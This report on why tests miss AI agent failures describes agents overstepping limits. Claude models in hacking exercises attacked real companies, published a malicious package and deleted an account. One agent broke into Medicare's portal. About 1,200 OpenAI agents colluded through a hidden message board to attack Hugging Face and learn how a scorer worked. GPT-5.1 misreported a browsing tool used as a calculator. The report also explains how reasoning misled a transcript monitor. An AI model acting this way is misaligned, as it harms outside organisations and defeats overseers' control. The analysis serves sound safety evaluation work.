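Before a developer at another company can write a test for a failure, people have to detect it, report it to someone who can act, and publish enough detail for an outsider to use. If half of all failures got through each of these steps, outsiders would learn of one in eight. Those failures would also be unrepresentative, because people complain about unpaid wages but usually not about misdirected statements.

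Two incidents from 2026 show how this works with agents. In both, an agent was running inside the company that developed it but acted on other organisations' real websites.

On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form, saying it might have information about one of the killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was stored in the site's records as spam and never reached the police. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

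The spam mark kept detectives from wasting time on the tip, but also from noticing that an AI model had sent it. Near misses are often hard to detect because when a safeguard stops the harm, the person who would have complained has no reason to.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) was published two days after the company notified the police. It describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It withholds the organisations' names and some of the detail, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.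 Those are good reasons, but the missing detail prevents outside testers from reproducing the test that Claude failed, though they can still write one of the same general type.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites, but it also means those evaluations can encounter a page like the Philadelphia form only if someone has copied it into the simulation.

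OpenAI's agent went further, breaking into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending and had failed to get non-public data from one government institute before it broke into the portal. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

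| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review that spanned billions of evaluation and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
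| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

The public heard within another five days, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's disclosure. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Detection took up to 54 days, and OpenAI's decision to report took at least another 29. In that time, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it.

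In both cases the developer told the affected organisation, which had noticed nothing. Developers keep complete transcripts and can search them later, but they miss any incident in the transcripts they don't search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, for a more serious kind of incident, missed a set of transcripts that contained one more case. A joinery firm has nobody to reread its agent's logs unless it gives the job to the bookkeeper or another model.

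Surprise alone doesn't make either incident unmodelled, since that depends on the threat model each company had before the run.

### METR's collection of agent incidents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has gathered 44 cases from three sources in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In each case, an agent clearly acted against the user's intention.

| Source | Cases | How METR chose them |
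|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests, on models that companies shared with it | 18 | It took the most interesting ones after a quick review of cheating incidents |
| Public documents | 24 | An AI agent searched for incidents, and METR included every one with a sufficiently detailed description |
| Companies in METR's assessment of February to March 2026 | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

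METR had found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, so the 18 are a small selection. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with its models, and the other three come from a single OpenAI blog post. These numbers reflect which companies publish detailed accounts. They are weak evidence of whose agents misbehave most, because a company that published nothing could have no cases in the count however its agents behaved.

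METR's collection leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes it more relevant to ordinary work. It also covers only deliberate acts against the user's wishes. That excludes an overlooked invoice, and it excludes the joinery firm's payday failure, because the agent did exactly what the office manager asked. Ordinary failures like these made up much of what the hospital teams had missed, so a developer who used the collection as a checklist would need another source for them.

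A Claude model scored each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. But a case in which the agent had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to enter the collection. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

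The 44 cases can't provide a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Assessors could still compare them with a developer's earlier threat model to measure its validity, as was done with incident reports for the hospitals. This would be only a start, since the cases were chosen partly for interest.

### Users' reactions as an oracle

Most failures in chat never become incident reports, because the user gets annoyed and moves on. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for that annoyance. AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations and look for users whose mood gets worse. They then check whether the assistant did something that might have caused the change, and group the answers into themes. The judges aren't told which failures to expect, so a worsening mood works a little like a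 crash in a fuzzer, as a general sign of trouble.

One user asked for a spreadsheet macro (a small program) to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and the assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking or making a backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data had gone. A judge who saw only the code might have thought it was fine. Another user felt an earthquake and asked where it was centred. The assistant named a different, weaker earthquake and stuck to its answer when the user objected.

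Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Worsening mood is therefore useful for deciding which conversations to review first, but it misses many violations. If mood worsened in one conversation in ten, for example, those conversations would make up only about 18% of the ones with violations.

Some harms also fall on people who aren't in the conversation. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user had the assistant polish a message asking someone for a gift card, which may have been a romance scam. The judges noticed it only because the user's pleas for money sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. The joinery firm's owner would probably thank her agent on Monday for clearing the invoices, and by the time she was upset, she would be talking to the bank instead of the agent.

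Sheahan checked that the judges could reproduce well-known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as users finding GPT-5 less warm than GPT-4o. This shows that the judges respond to real differences, but it is weaker evidence that they find unknown ones. Sheahan gives seven examples without counting how many of them existing tests had missed. More capable judges did better on conversations that human experts had labelled, so the method may improve as models do.

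### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

All of these searches begin after a model has done something wrong in the world. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is an attempt to get the same variety of situations before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
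2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add anything new to the list, fix a grader (a model with written instructions) for each item, and count how often each occurs. The count is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

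Step 3 is an open-ended question about what has gone wrong, so it might catch the joinery firm's payday problem, which graders written from the seven items would pass.

Replays are also hard to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations. A replay is therefore unlikely to trigger good behaviour that a model shows only when it detects signs of a test.

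The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their hypotheses before release. They improved the method and revised the forecasts after release, but before they had looked at the outcomes. For earlier releases, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

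They compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing set of deliberately difficult prompts, which covers nine categories of forbidden content. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

| Question | Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Did it predict the direction of large changes (at least 1.5-fold)? | 12 of 13 (92%) | Difficult prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
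| Did it predict the direction of all changes, large and small? | 20 of 27 | Difficult prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Whose rate for GPT-5.4 scored better, by category? | 6 of 9 | Difficult prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Whose rate for GPT-5.4 scored better, by category? | 11 of 20 | Previous model's rate: 9 of 20 |

The gap between 92% and 54% comes partly from one category. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, where the prompts produced no failures in any model and so gave no direction of change. Without those three, the difficult prompts were right 7 times out of 10 and the simulation 9 times out of 10. Still, a test that finds no failures in any model is not much help to a developer, and the random sample did detect the changes.

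The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast better than the previous model's rates, but its forecasts scored slightly worse on average. Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so a forecast of "no change" was hard to beat. In the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, the simulation came closer in 8. But a developer can't tell which categories have changed this much until after release.

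The simulation's lead over the difficult prompts also shrank, from eight of nine categories to six, after the researchers corrected an error that had made those prompts look worse than they were. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies would typically mean a real rate of about 7 to 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, when the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Assuming no change from the previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been far more accurate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect replay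 environment their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Graders counted the cases behind all these rates, both before and after release. If a grader misses half the cases of some behaviour, the forecast and the measured outcome will both tend to be half what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate.

### The search for new behaviour

The behaviour behind the 21-fold error is also the only new one the method has found. OpenAI discovered that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic and behaved as if it had run a search, which the company calls "calculator hacking". No existing category covered it. When the researchers later replayed conversations as they could have done before GPT-5.1's release, the automated audit identified this behaviour.

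Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 is evidence that replay can expose a failure for which nobody had written a test. But it is only one case, found in retrospect, and it was easy to find because it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. It also did little harm, since a user who asks for a sum and gets the right answer has lost very little, so the case doesn't show that replay finds serious omissions.

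For GPT-5.4, the researchers tested whether their list had missed any common kind of misaligned behaviour. They predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about one in 35,000 of the sampled conversations (0.003%). After release, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds. A behaviour occurring at that rate would be expected to appear 20 times, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such kinds, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

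The calculation assumes that the audit detects every new kind of behaviour that appears at least ten times. Calculator hacking is the only direct evidence for this, and an audit that detects a misused tool could still miss other failures, such as advice that harms only people in one profession. If the audits before and after release miss the same kind of behaviour, comparing them will not reveal it, just as two similar hazard teams can agree on a list that omits the same hazards.

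Behaviour below the threshold may still occur often. In a service that gives 100 million replies a day, something that happens once in 35,000 replies could occur almost 2,900 times daily. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, and recommends red teaming and targeted tests for such risks.

### What old conversations contain

The study doesn't settle whether replay finds more failures than a suite derived from a threat model. OpenAI takes its difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so both sides of the comparison used field data and differed only in how it was selected. The prompts are also meant to stress a model, not to forecast how often it will fail. A direct test would give a threat-model suite and a replay equal resources, freeze both before the same release, then count the serious failures in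 later use that each had exposed.

Replay is also limited because the conversations come from people using the old model. If the joinery firm replayed the day of the empty account with the new model, it might see the agent arrange the loan, because the situation in which the agent would use its new ability has already occurred. The firm could not discover the refunds this way, because records from before the owner began forwarding complaints contain none for the agent to mishandle. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a step change in what models can do.

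The sample also left out much of the work that resembles the firm's. It excluded business accounts, coding agents, and software that uses the model through OpenAI's API. It also excluded any conversation with a file attached, and invoices usually arrive as attachments.

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because its tools have to respond. Rebuilding every website and database as it was at the time is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on the live ones could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 runs in which its employees had used its coding agent, then showed a judge model a real and a simulated run and asked which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from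 guessing, once the simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

This is impressive, though the simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4 and could share blind spots. Code is also unusually easy to copy. The joinery firm could copy its mailbox, but not its bank or its suppliers. The simulator could repeat the bank's original responses if the new model paid the invoices in the same order as the old one, but it would have to invent Marsh Timber's answer if the new model asked for another week.

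In the chat study, the researchers generated only one reply per conversation because preliminary experiments with several turns had not improved the forecasts. The firm would need a longer replay to reach the day the wages fail.

OpenAI developed the method, ran it on its own models with its own graders, and holds the private data needed to repeat the study exactly. Registering the forecasts limited its freedom to choose a flattering result, and it reported that its main hypothesis failed. Outsiders can make a rougher check with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 of these for each of three models gave an average error of 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data, and correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. WildChat contains only chat, so outsiders would need a comparable public record of agents at work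 to check forecasts about agents.

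## Case study: agents that attacked real systems during security tests

In 2026, agents at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems during tests of how well the agents could hack. Both companies have published long accounts of the break-ins and of the earlier tests and warnings, so a reader can trace why testing missed each failure, whether because nobody thought of it, somebody judged it too unlikely, nobody wrote the test, the test had the wrong conditions, or the results didn't show what had happened.

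### Seven runs with the internet left open

Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and a target machine and has to retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave it access. One outside partner built all the exercises. Anthropic ran the models without their usual safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability. Anthropic counts four incidents, one of which consisted of four runs of the same exercise.

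| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found credentials that let it out onto the real internet | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and used one firm's leaked credentials to enter a live database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag on its target | It attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one; in the most aggressive run it downloaded user records and deleted an account |
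| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into a neighbouring machine, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | It gained administrator access to a third party's system and read one person's details |

Anthropic believes that the 15 machines belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them.

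The exercise triggered the failure in all seven runs, but nobody saw it in the results. An oracle that checks for the flag can't detect a break-in somewhere else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

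On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its accidental break-in at Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to have an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which a model might have reached the internet. The agent found three incidents, which Anthropic announced on 30 July. The fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that the agent had missed and that staff found while gathering material for METR.

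Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and from tests unrelated to security. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The search could have missed harm that didn't involve the internet. Milder cases, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, became public only in October.

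### What Anthropic's earlier tests had covered

Anthropic also audits its models' behaviour before release, but concedes that this testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. No earlier cybersecurity exercise had combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no intended solution within its scope.

The audits had already revealed both failings that Anthropic blames: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Earlier system cards described Claude Fable 5 talking itself into price-fixing in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview searching a computer for users' credentials. But Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely or measuring it across training runs.

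A tester who asked Mythos 5 about a single suspicious output, or reminded it of the permitted targets and watched only its next action, would probably have been reassured. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs from its incident one at a time, they judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning after only 1% of its actions. The effect of reminders also faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic is now extending its audits to runs of thousands of turns.

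A test aimed at one cause could also have missed another. Mythos 5 mostly described the internet as a simulation, whereas Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and assumed it had permission. When Anthropic made the target look more real in replays, Opus 4.7 engaged with it about as often as before (67% of replays, compared with 69%). A banner stating that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading pages or data.

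The suite had produced one weak warning sign. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that rewarded nothing except accepting that the task was impossible. The version without this practice was also penalised in training for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake and probably made the model less well behaved.

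This decision was understandable given the evidence at the time. A small drop on a broad suite could be noise or a large drop on a few situations that the suite barely covers. On scenarios written after the incidents, a version with more of this practice averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

### The tests built afterwards

Anthropic has since added three scenarios to its pre-release testing, using a more elaborate in-house version of its automated auditor, Petri. The table gives the share of runs in which each of three Anthropic models misbehaved.

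| Scenario | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, with the only solution out of scope: at least one severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Coding tasks that the model can't finish inside its sandbox: an attempt to get out | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| A simplified version of the Hugging Face attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A sandbox is an isolated computer meant to keep a model from reaching anything else. The capture-the-flag figures come from 150 runs, so the gap between 31% and 33% could easily be chance, but the gap between either figure and 82% could not. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models on all the replications. This is true for capture the flag, but on the sandbox tasks Anthropic's chart puts the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 higher, at 70%.

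Anthropic warns against reading the percentages as forecasts, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often a model in ordinary use is given an impossible task with unclear permissions. A harder problem is that in every harmful run, the model had correctly stated that at least part of its world was fake. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that would attack a real company from one that attacks only what it correctly recognises as a simulation. Anthropic suspects that models can tell that some scenarios are fake, for instance because another model wrote the supposedly human messages.

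The zeros in the last row would mean little if the test could not detect an attack. To check that it could, Anthropic ran it on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been deliberately trained on flawed tasks that reward cheating. That model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, so the scenario can expose at least one kind of badly trained model.

Better scenarios also need an oracle that the tested model's reasoning can't mislead. Anthropic tried one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

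The three scenarios measure how often known incidents might recur. They don't estimate what else is missing, and Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

### Severe cases of a known failing

Anthropic considers the incidents more serious than anything in its system cards, but not a new kind of misalignment. In each one, a single model pursued its assigned task without hiding evidence or working with other agents. Results from later models give this view some support. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 show less biased reasoning than Mythos 5, although Anthropic wasn't measuring this bias when it trained them. The company's general alignment work may have reduced it, which would make sense if the incidents were a more severe form of a problem Anthropic already knew how to reduce.

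However, "recklessness" is too vague to test for, as is the joinery firm's "the agent acts recklessly". A tester could use an entry such as "In a security exercise with no permitted solution, the agent finds signs that it is on the real internet and attacks a system outside the exercise." Anthropic's threat model probably had no such entry, since its testing did not anticipate the incidents.

It is less certain whether a competent tester could have written that entry from Anthropic's existing documents. The system cards described models that went looking for credentials, the company had deliberately built impossible training tasks, and security engineers know that people misconfigure networks. Blind assessors could settle the question by writing thirty tests each from the documents as they stood in June. If few of them combined these three elements, it would be right to call the combination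 unmodelled, though not the behaviour itself.

The incidents also changed Anthropic's view of how much harm these failings can do. Its earlier underestimate resembles the error in Boeing's assessment, which listed unwanted MCAS movement but rated its severity too low. A company that regards recklessness as a mild fault will write mild tests for it, and good results will seem to confirm that the fault is mild.

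### The message board at OpenAI

OpenAI had planned for agents trying to reach the internet. Its August technical report lists the dangers its controls were meant to address, including uncontrolled outbound traffic and too little visibility into what models did on the network. The agents worked in separate sandboxes and got their software from an internal package service, and the company already had processes for security validation and red teaming.

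Those controls depended on two wrong assumptions. One was that the package service was a safe substitute for the internet. The service could go online to fetch software, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them send their own requests through it. They then used other flaws, along with leaked credentials, to get into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI now plans to look for weaknesses across components and supporting services, rather than only testing individual systems or controls.

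The other assumption was that agents with separate tasks would work separately. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and replied, using the service as a message board.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents handed out assignments and built shared tools. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, including information that reached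 the board only after their own run had ended. A developer who tested one agent in one sandbox would not have seen this behaviour, however often she repeated the test, because a lone agent has no other agents to leave information for.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR can't rule out that they gave a misleading picture. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but METR says nothing important to the conclusions is missing except where the report notes it.

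Tests of the finished product would probably not have revealed the danger either. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such compromises could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs under research conditions and 0.1% under product conditions. A tester who ran the product 300 times would have a 74% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

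### Warnings before the break-in

Agents were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Parts of the failure were visible inside OpenAI more than six weeks before the agents reached those systems.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board |
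| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to agents using the package service to communicate | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After the package service broke down, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI closed the known routes and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
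| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated, began stopping the tests and connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July |

By the day after the tests resumed, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board.

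Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. They look worse to a reader who knows what happened next. In late June, responders were looking at agents that had scanned a network during a hacking test, as hacking agents tend to do. The 5 July discovery was much less ambiguous, since agents had taken over a service that OpenAI relied on to contain them. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

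Part of the trouble was that people treated the events as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first saw even the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Security teams close the flaws they find, as OpenAI's did, but somebody also had to ask why agents with different tasks were helping one another, because the agents would probably look for a new channel once the old one closed.

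The company's executives may have heard concerns about monitoring even earlier. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had told executives by email that the newest models lacked appropriate monitoring during testing. According to the Times, which saw messages, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep releases on time. If the report is accurate, the company knew about the gap in monitoring and accepted it.

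OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. METR's investigation did not cover safeguards, so it did not independently check that estimate.

How "unmodelled" the cooperation was therefore depends on the date. One of the investigators titled a personal account of the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Since the investigator studies such agents, this surprise is some evidence that few outsiders would have listed cooperation as a threat in April. By the end of June, OpenAI's responders had seen agents communicating through the package service. Anyone writing tests in July could have included cooperation if those responders had told them about it.

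### Tasks with no permitted solution

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a program through a specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the set included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the count includes each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

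METR cites a higher estimate from the benchmark's creators, who think 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. The two figures may be compatible, because OpenAI's scoring accepted a correct answer however the agent got it, so a model could have "solved" some of the impossible tasks by another route.

The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face, because they already knew how to produce the correct answers and OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained them. They had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the July message board, but they believed from reading the benchmark's paper that the scorer would make this check. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions.

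Both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases involved impossible tasks. The two developers had separate test suites, but both had overlooked what a persistent agent does when it has no permitted way to finish and no easy way to stop. Comparing their test suites beforehand would not have exposed the omission, just as neither English hospital team could have learned about omitted doses from the other. Anthropic's replays suggest that the lack of an easy way to stop matters a great deal. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

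Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every exercise is solvable before they run it. This makes the exercises safer, but it also removes the condition that exposed the failure, an impossible task. The company therefore has to create impossible tasks deliberately in simulations, as it does in its new scenarios.

The joinery firm's agent will meet the same condition whenever a £2,600 invoice is due and the owner is on a long flight. A test for this would leave the agent no authorised way to pay, and the correct behaviour would be to message the owner and not pay. The test's oracle should also check what else the agent accessed or changed while it was stuck.

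### A problem caught during training

Histories of accidents leave out the failures that tests prevented. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

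Anthropic already had reason to look for this kind of cheating, because it had detected the problem only late in the training of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had been building monitoring tools ever since. But Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some flagged training tasks as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. This resembles OpenAI's response to its June alert, when people saw the monitor's warning and decided that they didn't need to stop.

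### Where each failure was lost

| Failure | Stage at which it was lost | What found it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models attack real systems when an exercise has no solution in scope | Wrong conditions: audits had covered the failings, but not this combination | A review of old transcripts, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident |
| The same break-ins, as they happened in the exercises | Results: the flag was the measure of success, and Anthropic reviewed only a sample of transcripts | Searches of 141,000 and 481 million transcripts, and a set that staff found by hand |
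| The released Mythos 5 is less well aligned than the alternative version | Judged too small to matter: the difference was within normal variation | The incidents, and comparisons made afterwards |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet through the package service | Wrong assumption: OpenAI had planned for the danger but trusted the service | An internal team in late May |
| OpenAI's agents cooperate across separate tasks | Apparently not thought of at first, then seen but not escalated | An internal team in late May, and responders on 27 June |
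| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Judged tolerable: tests continued after the June alert and resumed after the July repairs | Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents after an alert on 19 July |
| Claude Mythos Preview learns to write for an imagined reviewer and to exploit a reward for honesty | Not lost | Anthropic, which noticed the signs during training |

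## Rare and severe failures that sampling does not reach

Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic encountered tasks they couldn't solve so often that the resulting break-ins were discovered within months. Other failures are so rare that a developer could sample ordinary work for years without seeing one, and so severe that she can't safely wait for the first. Tests written from a threat model may be the only practical tests for these failures.

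### The rule of three

Three hundred clean runs of the test with changed bank details put the agent's failure rate below about 1%. The same reasoning works for any number of independent sessions, *n*. Set the chance that all of them are clean, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5%, and take logarithms to find the failure rate *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

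A test record with no failures therefore gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no misgrading by one model in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 930. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. Showing 99.999% reliability by direct sampling would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

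The rule also assumes that the test sessions resemble real ones and that the oracle catches every failure. If the oracle catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for a failure. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which one program became steadily more reliable as programmers removed its bugs. They estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target,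 and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

They found one exception, where a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. The expected testing time then drops to 1.3 years. The joinery firm's agent works once a week, so its developer can also test it much faster than the firm uses it. But each session takes minutes, and a person or a program has to judge the result.

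*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that, for an observer with no other information, a system that has run for time *t₀* without failing has a *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*) chance of running for a further time *t* without failing. After 300 failure-free sessions, the chance of another 300 is 50%, and the chance of another 2,700 is 10%. To have a 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion.

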